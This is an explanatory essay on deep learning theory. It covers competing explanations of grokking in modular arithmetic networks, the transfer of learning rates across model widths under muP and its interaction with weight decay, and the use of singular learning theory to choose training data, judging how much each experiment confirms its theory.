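Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights. They trained networks while holding the norm at different values. The training loss was close to zero at any norm above a certain level, but the test loss was lowest in a narrow range around some value w_c. On their account, a network with larger weights than this quickly finds a solution that fits only the training data. It stays near that solution until weight decay has shrunk the weights enough. If weight decay of strength γ is the only force acting on a network that starts with norm w₀, the norm reaches w_c after a time

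t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay before the model generalizes. On modular addition, the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, as predicted.

Liu and colleagues also used the account to create and remove grokking. They created it in digit recognition by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and starting with much larger weights than usual. Similar changes delayed generalization, less dramatically, in networks that judged film reviews or predicted a property of molecules. To remove it in modular addition, they started with weights 20% smaller than usual and held the weight norm constant. Test accuracy then rose almost in step with training accuracy.

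Larger starting weights raise the norm, but they also encourage "lazy" training, in which a network fits the data while barely changing its internal features. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to lazy training, so their account and the weight-norm account both predict that larger starting weights will delay generalization.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the norm more directly on addition modulo 59. In ordinary runs, the norm was about 54.5 when the network generalized. They then repeated the runs, but once a network had memorized the training data, they rescaled its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

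| Norm, as a multiple of its usual value at grokking | Median steps before generalizing |
| --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Networks generalized at all four norms, so grokking doesn't require the norm to fall to one particular value. But raising the norm by about half made the delay before generalization 19 times as long, which is strong evidence that the norm affects the timing. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterward, had little effect. None of the networks at the highest norm generalized within 20,000 steps. In an earlier report, the same group had stopped training at 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking altogether.

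The weight norm affected the timing of grokking much less in a network with layer normalization, which cancels much of the effect of scaling the weights.

### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, meaning mechanisms inside the network. The memorizing circuit stores the answers to the training questions. The generalizing circuit computes the sum. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found this circuit in trained networks. It represents numbers as angles and gives each candidate answer c to the question a + b the score

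Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k. If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, some of the cosines are very likely to be much smaller.

A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. The loss rewards large logits and weight decay penalizes large weights, so training should eventually favour the more efficient circuit. On this theory, grokking occurs when the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues reproduced the delay in generalization in a simulation that used two fixed lookup tables as the circuits. When they made both circuits equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared. When they made the generalizing circuit less efficient, the simulated network never generalized. The simulation shows that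 these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

Up to this point, the theory only accommodates what Power and colleagues had found. Its new predictions come from how efficiency depends on the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each extra answer it stores, while a generalizing circuit can handle extra examples without more weight. Suppose the generalizing circuit needs a weight norm of 30 to reach a given level of confidence, however many examples there are, and the memorizing circuit needs 20 for 500 examples, 30 for 1,000 and 40 for 2,000. Training should then favour memorizing below 1,000 examples and generalizing above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. It should not depend on the strength of weight decay, which doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

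They checked the premise by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from the generalizing circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce logits of a given size, but the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random seed, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

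### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If there is a critical dataset size, a network that has generalized should stop generalizing when it trains further on too few examples to reach that size. The memorizing circuit is more efficient with so few examples, so training should shift weight back to it. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and knew of no earlier report of it.

To look for ungrokking, researchers trained networks on all 12,769 questions until they answered every one correctly, then continued training them on only a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the omitted questions fell sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero, although the networks still answered every question in the subset correctly. The results were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also appeared on other mathematical tasks, and on most of them the threshold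 did not depend on weight decay.

Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks forget old skills when they learn new ones, so the loss of accuracy alone would have been weak evidence. But that kind of forgetting usually involves new examples, and this experiment only removed examples. Ordinary forgetting also gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold, let alone one that stays the same when weight decay changes. These details make the result hard to explain without something like circuit efficiency.

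Another theory had already predicted a critical dataset size. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues argued that a network generalizes when it arranges the numbers in a regular pattern internally, and that it needs enough examples to determine the pattern. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, they calculated a threshold at about 40% of the possible sums, and their experiments agreed with this. However, their threshold applies to networks that learn from scratch. Once the regular pattern has formed, it also fits any smaller set of examples perfectly, so their theory gives no reason for a network to lose it. Ungrokking, unlike the existence of a threshold, was therefore comparatively novel with respect to this rival theory.

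Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Training might then settle on one of them or end with a mixture of both. A mixture would give middling test accuracy long after the network had memorized its training data, an outcome Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended in this state, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

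Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allowed either outcome. If each of the 200 networks had generalized fully or not at all, the researchers could have said that one circuit always dominates. They also guess that many of the networks that partly generalized would have generalized fully with more training, so their partial generalization may have been temporary rather than a lasting balance between circuits.

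The critical size is also less definite than the theory suggests. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples ended with a test accuracy of about 70%. Networks trained first on the full set and then on only 800 to 1,000 examples ended with the same accuracy. If efficiency alone determined the final mixture of circuits, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues accept that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

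### Interventions that every account predicts

Increasing weight decay is the most reliable way to speed up grokking, but its success gives little evidence about which theory is right. On the weight-norm account, it works because the weights shrink sooner. On the circuit-efficiency account, it works because it strengthens the bias toward the efficient circuit. On the theory about regular patterns, it works because it restrains the part of the network that would otherwise memorize.

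Two people who had proposed early explanations of grokking ran into this problem in an online discussion. One thought that training favours general circuits because more examples reinforce them, and said that this predicted the benefit of weight decay. The other, who later helped to write the circuit-efficiency paper, thought that training wanders almost at random until it finds the generalizing solution, which it can then make very confident. This second person replied that their explanation predicted the same benefit if one assumed that weight decay favours general circuits. Both explanations needed that assumption, and the prediction came mostly from it.

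The second person also suggested a test that seemed to favour their own explanation: once grokking had clearly begun, raising the learning rate by a large factor should speed up the rest of it by about the same factor. When readers tried this, the first attempt looked promising, but in later ones the higher rate often destroyed the network's progress. The second person conceded that this counted against their explanation. These quick experiments were more informative than the benefit of weight decay because their results could count against one of the explanations.

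### Rounding errors and growing confidence

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their theory is its reliance on weight decay, since networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself similarly tends toward efficient circuits. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that their experiments did not test.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, proposed a different explanation with two separate parts. The first deals with why grokking usually fails without weight decay. Let m be the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the others, so that the probability of the correct answer is

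1 / (1 + e^{−m}).

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding e^{−m} to 1 gives exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient for the correct answer vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Weight decay normally limits the logits, but without it they keep growing until learning stalls.

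In their experiments without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, which happened later with more precise 64-bit arithmetic. They then replaced eˣ in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

With this function, called StableMax, networks grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay. Their weight norm rose substantially as they grokked, which contradicts any theory that requires the norm to fall.

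StableMax is a fat-handed intervention because it changes the loss function as well as preventing the rounding error. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) ran a cleaner test by rearranging the calculation to preserve the tiny number without mathematically changing the loss. They trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy rose to 61%, then fell to 23% when the margin reached the threshold. With the corrected calculation, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

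Networks trained with weight decay on addition modulo 31 still grokked with the corrected calculation, but sooner. So rounding errors can slow or stop generalization, but they can't be the whole reason for the delay. The correction also removed "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that other researchers had proposed as a cause of grokking. Since the networks grokked without these spikes, they aren't necessary for grokking.

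The second part of the explanation by Prieto and colleagues is about the delay itself. Once a network has memorized its training data, they found, the gradient mostly scales up the existing weights. This raises the network's confidence and lowers the loss, but teaches it nothing new. They therefore removed that part of the gradient at every step:

∇⊥L = ∇L − [(θ·∇L)/(θ·θ)] θ.

Networks trained in this way generalized without first overfitting. One learned subtraction perfectly within 400 steps.

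Both the weight-norm account and the account based on growing confidence predict that this method will work, so the result does little to separate them. A small step at right angles to the weights barely changes their norm, so with plain gradient descent the method is close to the constant-norm training that Liu and colleagues had used to remove the delay. StableMax is a better test between the two accounts, because the norm rose and the networks still generalized.

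Growing confidence may explain why generalization comes late, but it doesn't obviously explain ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalized loses the ability when trained further on fewer than a certain number of examples. Circuit efficiency does explain this, at least for training with weight decay. The accounts may be partly compatible, with efficiency determining which solution training ends up with, and the weight norm and the growth of the logits determining how long it takes.

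None of these accounts is likely to cover every case. Prieto and colleagues cite work by Neil Mallinar and others, who found grokking in models that are not neural networks and do not learn by gradient descent. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a more general account, in which models first find a complex solution that fits the data and later move to a simpler one. In that account, the weight norm is only one possible measure of complexity.

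### Prime numbers and practical relevance

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) constructed a deliberately absurd theory of grokking. Using an example from earlier research, they rounded the network's parameters and counted how many were prime. The count closely tracked test accuracy. One could then claim that hidden symmetries in arithmetic make training favour prime-valued weights.

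Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that so many quantities change while a network generalizes that anyone who looks for a matching curve afterwards will find one. In the usual experiments with weight decay, the weights shrink as the network generalizes, so many quantities that depend on their size will change at about the same time. The prime-number theory suggests an intervention, a penalty on the number of prime parameters, which Jeffares and van der Schaar expect to be unproductive. But the theory doesn't imply a critical dataset size, and it would not have led anyone to remove training examples and look for a sharp fall in accuracy.

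They also doubt that grokking matters much in practice. It occurs mainly on small mathematical datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, researchers have generally had to increase the size of the starting weights to produce it, and attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. Explaining something so rare may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. Prieto and colleagues think it may be more common, and cite reports of similar behaviour in vision and language tasks.

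Even if grokking never matters in practice, it can help researchers decide between theories that do. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves recommend using such artificial cases to stress-test broad theories of learning. Modular addition suits this purpose well because researchers can check a network on every possible question, know which algorithm it learns, and can train hundreds of copies. It would be much harder to establish in a large language model that accuracy collapses at a particular dataset size regardless of the weight decay.

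A theory that passes such a test may still not apply to larger models. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation needs two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. A language model has many circuits for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them. So even if the theory is right about modular addition, we shouldn't expect a language model to show one sharp transition.

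## Learning rates carried from small models to large ones

The circuit-efficiency theory predicted that a network would lose its ability to generalize below some dataset size, but it didn't give the size. With the theory behind the maximal update parametrization (muP), researchers can calculate in advance what learning rate to use in a large network, given the best rate for a small one.

Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one extrapolates across model sizes. Both models train on the same kind of data, and researchers judge them mostly by their loss on more of that data, so a successful transfer is not evidence about distribution shift. The transfer is still valuable, because few people can afford to train a model with billions of parameters dozens of times to find a good learning rate.

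### Why the best rate depends on width

The width n of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. Each unit adds up n weighted inputs. Because the starting weights are random, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only as √n. Giving the starting weights a variance of 1/n therefore keeps the sum about the same size at any width.

The cancellation disappears when training begins. For a single example, the gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by a factor g that all the unit's weights share. Gradient descent then changes the unit's output by

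Σⱼ Δwⱼxⱼ = −ηg Σⱼ xⱼ².

Every term has the same sign, so the change grows in proportion to n. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, moves every weight by roughly η, and the output again changes in proportion to n. A hidden layer's learning rate under Adam must therefore fall as 1/n for the output to change by the same amount at every width.

Suppose the inputs all have size 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. In a layer of width 256, one fully aligned update changes a unit's output by 256 × 0.001 = 0.256. At width 4,096, the same rate would change it by 4.096, about four times the output's original size. The rule divides the rate by 4,096/256 = 16, to 0.0000625, which brings the change back to 0.256.

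This assumes that updates point in much the same direction as the layer's inputs, while the weights themselves remain unaligned with the inputs. If updates were as unaligned as random weights, the two changes at a learning rate of 0.001 would be about 0.016 and 0.064, so the right divisor would be 4 rather than 16.

Other layers need other rules. The embedding layer of a language model looks up a list of numbers for each token, without adding anything across the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. The rules for Adam are:

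| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input or embedding | constant | constant |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n |

Unlike muP, common practice initializes the output layer's weights with a variance of 1/n and uses a single learning rate for all layers. In a wide network, a rate low enough for the hidden layers leaves the embeddings almost untrained. In transformers, muP also changes how attention scores scale with the dimension of the vectors being compared.

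Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived muP in 2021 by requiring that every layer keep learning and its values stay bounded as the network's width goes to infinity. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) points out that the derivation also assumes the dataset and the number of training steps stay fixed as the width grows. In practice, people train larger models on more data and for many more steps than a layer has units.

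### Tuning a small proxy

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tuned a small proxy model, then copied its settings to a large one, adjusting them by the muP rules. When they increased the width of a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten with ordinary scaling but stayed almost the same with muP.

They then tried translation, using a proxy with a quarter of the full model's width. With the same computing budget, tuning the proxy gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model. When they copied the proxy's settings without muP, training diverged.

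The largest test used a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Its proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. The search on the proxy used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter model on a range of tasks.

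Yang and colleagues reported two confounds in that comparison. The rerun used a different type of attention by mistake, and they trained the muP model with more precise arithmetic than the rerun because it had run into numerical problems. They also did not search for the best learning rate at full size, since the method was meant to avoid that search. The experiment shows that the transferred settings worked well at 6.7 billion parameters, but the evidence that the best learning rate stays the same as models grow comes from smaller models.

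Even a perfect derivation would not fully explain why this works. The small proxy model must be wide enough that its best learning rate matches the large model's, but narrow enough that the large model still performs much better, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues called it a theoretical puzzle that both conditions can hold at once.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) shows when it is worth tuning a small model and reusing its settings. Suppose the best achievable loss at width n differs from its infinite-width limit by an amount proportional to n^(−α), and the best hyperparameter setting differs from its own limit by an amount proportional to n^(−β). Near the optimum, the added loss grows with the square of the error in the setting, so using the setting from a small model of width n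 adds about n^(−2β) to the full model's loss. For large enough compute budgets, tuning the small model beats tuning the full model only if 2β is greater than α.

The theory of muP doesn't imply that transfer will beat direct tuning. Ghosh and colleagues built artificial tasks on which transfer was no better, even with muP. In one, the best learning rate suddenly shifted at a width of 8,192, so a smaller proxy model would have been misleading. They conjecture that in real language models, a few directions of weight change account for most of the drop in loss and look much the same at every width, so the best learning rate settles at a small width.

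*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a nonzero value as width grows. The proof covers only deep linear networks trained by plain gradient descent with the first and last layers fixed. By then, practitioners had been relying on the effect in transformers for years.

### The weight-decay challenge

Several groups had noticed that learning rates transferred well under muP only with a particular form of weight decay. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argued that this form works because it cancels muP's scaling for most of training.

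They trained LLaMA language models with widths from 128 to 2,048, the largest with about a billion parameters, for 20,000 steps. If a layer has weights W, inputs X and outputs Y = WX, then an update ΔW changes the outputs by a relative amount

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (alignment ratio) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

The alignment ratio measures how well the update lines up with the inputs relative to how well the existing weights do. Under muP's assumption, the ratio grows as the square root of the network's width, so it should be four times as large at width 2,048 as at width 128. This held only very briefly at the start of training. The ratio then fell to about 1 at both widths, so both networks needed relative updates of the same size.

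Part of the reason is the batch size. The derivation above used one example, whose update lines up perfectly with its own input. A real update averages over a batch of B examples, and the other examples also change the output for that input. Each of their effects is weaker than the example's own by a factor of about √n, but together they are about √B times as large as one of them, so they can outweigh the example's own effect when B is larger than n. Kosson and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch and layers with at most 6,144 inputs, so the other examples' effects dominated once the gradients of different examples were no longer aligned. In muP's infinite-width limit, n is always larger than B.

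Weight decay matters because of how it interacts with the learning rate. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, every step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. After a while the shrinking balances the growth from updates, and the relative update size settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). When muP divides η by 16, there are two options:

- Standard weight decay leaves λ alone. Relative updates end up four times smaller, as muP prescribes.
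- Independent weight decay multiplies λ by 16. The product ηλ doesn't change, so relative updates end up the same size at both widths, which contradicts muP.

The second option transferred much better. The table shows the best learning rate at each width before division by muP's factor, so if transfer were perfect, every number in a column would be the same.

| Width | Independent weight decay | Standard weight decay | No weight decay |
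| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

With standard weight decay, the best rate applied to the hidden layers at width 2,048 was 0.064/16 = 0.004, which is half the best rate at width 128. Under muP's rule, it should have been a sixteenth. The choice of weight decay affected whether the best learning rate for a large model could be predicted from a small one, but it hardly changed the lowest loss at width 2,048, which was 2.801 with independent decay and 2.798 with standard decay.

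With independent weight decay, muP's scaling makes the wide network's relative updates start out 16 times smaller than they would otherwise be, then gradually catch up. This resembles warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. Kosson and colleagues therefore removed muP's scaling and added explicit warmup. A longer linear warmup didn't restore good transfer but an exponential one did, although it could need tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates.

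This produces the effect without the proposed cause, which is strong evidence that muP's scaling isn't necessary throughout training. The alignment assumption also broke down in a run without weight decay, which weakens the defense that Yang and colleagues had already listed weight decay among the settings that don't transfer. The experiments were limited to AdamW and a simplified muP that kept the ordinary starting weights. In image classifiers, learning rates still transferred better with independent weight decay than with standard decay, but neither worked as well as in language models, and the extra warmup seemed unnecessary.

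### Embeddings, depth and longer training

Kalra and Barkeshli reached a different conclusion, that most of muP's advantage comes from not reducing the embedding layer's learning rate as models get wider. They started from a baseline that scaled every layer's learning rate as 1/n, where n is the model's width. This baseline differed from muP in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048. When they stopped reducing the embedding layer's rate in the baseline, learning rates transferred across widths about as well as they did with muP. Training became unstable when they reduced that rate in muP.

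Kalra and Barkeshli also found that some very stable combinations transferred reliably without weight decay, and that weight decay could not fix the unstable ones. This seems to contradict Kosson and colleagues, but each study held constant what the other found important. Kosson's group fixed the embedding layer's learning rate at a good value and varied the treatment of the hidden layers, while Kalra and Barkeshli scaled the hidden layers as 1/n in every combination. Kalra and Barkeshli also ran each configuration with only one random seed, so small differences between combinations may be noise.

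The embedding result supports part of the derivation. Yang and colleagues had warned that lowering the rate for all layers would leave the embeddings of wide models untrained, because a lookup doesn't sum across the width. They gave this explanation well before anyone had isolated the effect. That explanation doesn't account for why training a layer too slowly makes the whole network unstable, which surprised Kalra and Barkeshli.

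Other work from 2026 tests how far the rules extend:

- *Training length.* *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that muP carried the best rate across widths, but that longer runs still favoured lower rates. It adds a separate rule for training length. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which transfer worked mainly early in training and needed adjusted weight decay to last longer, which fits the account by Kosson and colleagues.
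- *Depth.* In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), muP transferred well across width but not to a much deeper image model. The original theory covers only width, so this doesn't count against it. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) compares two extensions to depth, one of which transferred the best rate while the other failed. With layer normalization, ordinary scaling also transferred across depth, so the successful extension's transfer there is weak evidence for its theory. Ordinary scaling did fail when width and depth grew together.

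### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues count the transfer of settings from small to large models among the practical successes of theory. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call learning mechanics after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. It would describe training through coarse averages, and researchers should judge it by whether its quantitative predictions match measurements. They compare the study of settings such as the learning rate to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without solving for the fluid's motion. Similarly, researchers can use muP to set a learning rate without predicting what the network will learn.

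Much of Simon and colleagues' programme relies on what they call the discretization hypothesis, that finite networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. They say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide would falsify it. The weight-decay results show that taking width to infinity while holding everything else fixed can give the wrong rule for a real training run, though they don't identify such a benefit. Simon and colleagues allow for such errors. They discuss limits in which data and model size grow together, and think these may be necessary to explain transfer. They also want a mature theory to explain its interim assumptions from first principles, and muP's alignment assumption is an obvious one to explain.

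A sceptic who reviewed their paper online thought it made a better case that some theory exists than that the theory is useful. The reviewer complained that most of the field's results explained effects experimenters had already found. The reviewer accepted muP as the notable exception, but added that one can also find such rules by experiment or derive them from a toy model.

A few days later the reviewer partly retracted this. They had thought of muP as one brilliant person's achievement, then read further and found that it grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through very wide random networks. They now credited the field with at least one tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but still thought a theory of why networks generalize was far off. The retraction seems fair, but it concerns the progress of a research tradition and doesn't answer the point about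 toy models.

### What a correct learning rate confirms

The 1/n rule came from the theory and wasn't fitted to the best learning rates of large models, so its success in the transfer experiments could in principle support the theory's core and not just a fitted parameter. But the prediction wasn't very risky. Someone guessing at random among no change, 1/√n and 1/n would be right a third of the time, so getting the exponent right would multiply the odds that the theory is true by three at most. A researcher with no theory could also measure the best rate at several small widths, fit a curve and extend it to larger ones.

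The 1/n rule follows both from a few lines of arithmetic about aligned updates and from the much heavier mathematics of infinite-width limits, so a good learning rate at 6.7 billion parameters supports both derivations equally. Yang and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the full theory, that muP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. Katie Everett and others found in 2024 that learning rates transfer just as well or better with ordinary starting weights, provided each layer has a suitable learning rate. This counts against that conclusion, but not against the 1/n rule.

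Both derivations share the alignment assumption, which failed soon after training began in the runs by Kosson and colleagues. The rule still gave the right learning rate, but only when combined with a form of weight decay that undid the rule's effect on later updates. Those runs therefore confirm the combination of the rule and the weight decay, and practitioners had adopted the weight decay because it worked. The runs also support the derivation for the start of training, where its assumption held, and the embedding experiments support its distinction between layers that sum across the width and layers that don't.

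A stronger test would use batches much smaller than the network's width. According to Kosson and colleagues' analysis, updates should then stay aligned with the inputs, as muP assumes. If the weights also stay unaligned, as the derivation requires, learning rates should transfer with standard weight decay, and independent decay should make transfer worse. Fitting a curve to the best rates from ordinary large-batch runs would give no reason to expect this reversal.

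## Choosing training data to select which algorithm a network learns

Two networks trained on the same data can learn different rules that agree on every training example but disagree on new ones. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used singular learning theory to work out which training examples to emphasize so that networks would learn one rule rather than another. Unlike the learning-rate experiments, their main test evaluated the result on out-of-distribution data.

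### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. It measures this redundancy by how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. The local learning coefficient is

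λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to 0.

The network with two weights and the loss ½(uv − 1)², whose minima differed so much in sharpness, has perfect weights along the curve uv = 1. Its good weights form a thin strip along that curve, with a width proportional to √ε. Halving ε divides the strip's area by √2, so λ is ½. This is true both at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1, although the second point is about fifty times as sharp. If only one point were perfect, the good region would shrink in both directions and λ would be 1. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in a network with d weights has λ = d/2. Redundancy lowers λ, so it works as a measure of a solution's effective complexity.

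The theory is about Bayesian learners, which begin with a probability for every setting of the weights and update it on n examples. If A and B are two solutions with losses L_A and L_B, then approximately

log(odds of A over B) = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner assigns a higher probability to the one with the lower learning coefficient. With 1,000 examples and coefficients that differ by 1, the odds for that solution are about a thousand to one. Real networks learn by gradient descent, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that they only hypothesise that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would consider more probable.

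### From susceptibilities to new data

A susceptibility is the response of some property of the network to a small change in the data. Suppose researchers shift a small share h of the training distribution onto one example x. If φ is the property and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the weights a Bayesian learner considers plausible, then

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L),

where the derivative is taken at h = 0, β is a constant that controls how widely the plausible weights spread, ℓₓ is the loss on x and L is the average loss. Giving x more weight favours settings with a low loss on x. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ rises.

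Researchers can estimate the covariance without retraining. They start from a trained network, use noisy gradient descent to sample nearby weights, and record how φ and the loss on each example vary together. *Structural Inference* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, explains that if φ is the extra loss near a solution, the susceptibility is a kind of rate of change of the learning coefficient.

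With several properties and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ. A small change dh in the data then changes the properties by dμ = χ dh, ignoring constants. Patterning runs this backwards. Researchers choose the change they want and calculate

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. This gives the smallest change in the data that would have the desired effect if responses stayed proportional to changes.

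### Speeding up and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model uses. Such models usually develop an induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "the" and predicts "cat".

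They measured how each of the 16 heads responded to each token in a large sample of text, then looked for the main patterns in the responses. The second-largest pattern mostly separated repeated phrases from other text. So they retrained the model, multiplying the loss on tokens at the repeated-phrase end by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four random seeds for each weight.

Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0, and formed sooner with weights of 2 and 4. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

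These results are weak evidence for the theory, because almost anyone would expect a network to be bad at continuing repeated phrases if its training ignored them. Wang and Murfet note that the pattern they used reliably matches a simple definition of a repeated phrase. Weighting tokens by that definition might have worked equally well, and would have avoided measurements that took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They did not report that comparison. In two further experiments, they altered other internal structures with edits they chose by hand, such as replacing long runs of spaces with single ones, so the matrix isn't always needed.

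### Two rules for parentheses

The harder test used a task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. A network reads up to 40 parentheses and answers true or false. Half the training sequences are properly nested, such as (()()), and have the label "true". The rest have unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and have the label "false". Two rules fit these data perfectly:

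- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Nested also requires that no parenthesis closes before one has opened to match it.

The out-of-distribution test consists of sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't nested. A network that follows Nested scores 1, and a network that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

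Anyone who knew which rule they wanted could add a few sequences like ))(( with the right label. Wang and Murfet instead tried to steer networks using only sequences on which the rules agree. Their target was to lower the learning coefficient of one solution and raise that of the other. If the two rows of χ are uncorrelated and equally large, the formula reduces to weighting each example by the difference between its two susceptibilities:

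dh ∝ χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested), to favour Nested.

They measured 1,024 training sequences in 30 networks and compared the three networks that followed Nested most closely with the three that followed it least. Two kinds of "false" sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and emphasizing them should raise the complexity of Nested. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra parentheses of one kind, and through much of their length more parentheses have been closed than opened. Emphasizing these should raise the complexity of Equal-Count.

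Wang and Murfet then generated thousands of new sequences of each kind, replaced some of the ordinary "false" examples with them, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. They also measured the learning coefficients of 15 existing networks on each version.

| Training data | Intended change in complexity | Measured change in complexity | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
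| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Nested rises | Nested rises, Equal-Count barely changes | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Equal-Count rises | Both fall, Nested by much more | 0.497 |

All 100 networks in the middle row learned Equal-Count, even though near misses of the nesting rule might be expected to teach networks to nest. The bottom row also moved in the predicted direction, but in a way the researchers had not intended. They suggest that the changes were too large for the linear approximation. That is plausible, because the theory is about infinitesimal changes, and they had removed more than a third of the original "false" examples in one version and about two-thirds in the other.

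The bottom row is evidence against the linear approximation but fairly good evidence for the learning coefficient. Equal-Count's complexity moved in the wrong direction, yet behaviour still followed the gap between the two solutions. However, with only two modified datasets, guessing at random would get both directions right a quarter of the time, so the directions alone can't favour the theory over guessing by more than four to one.

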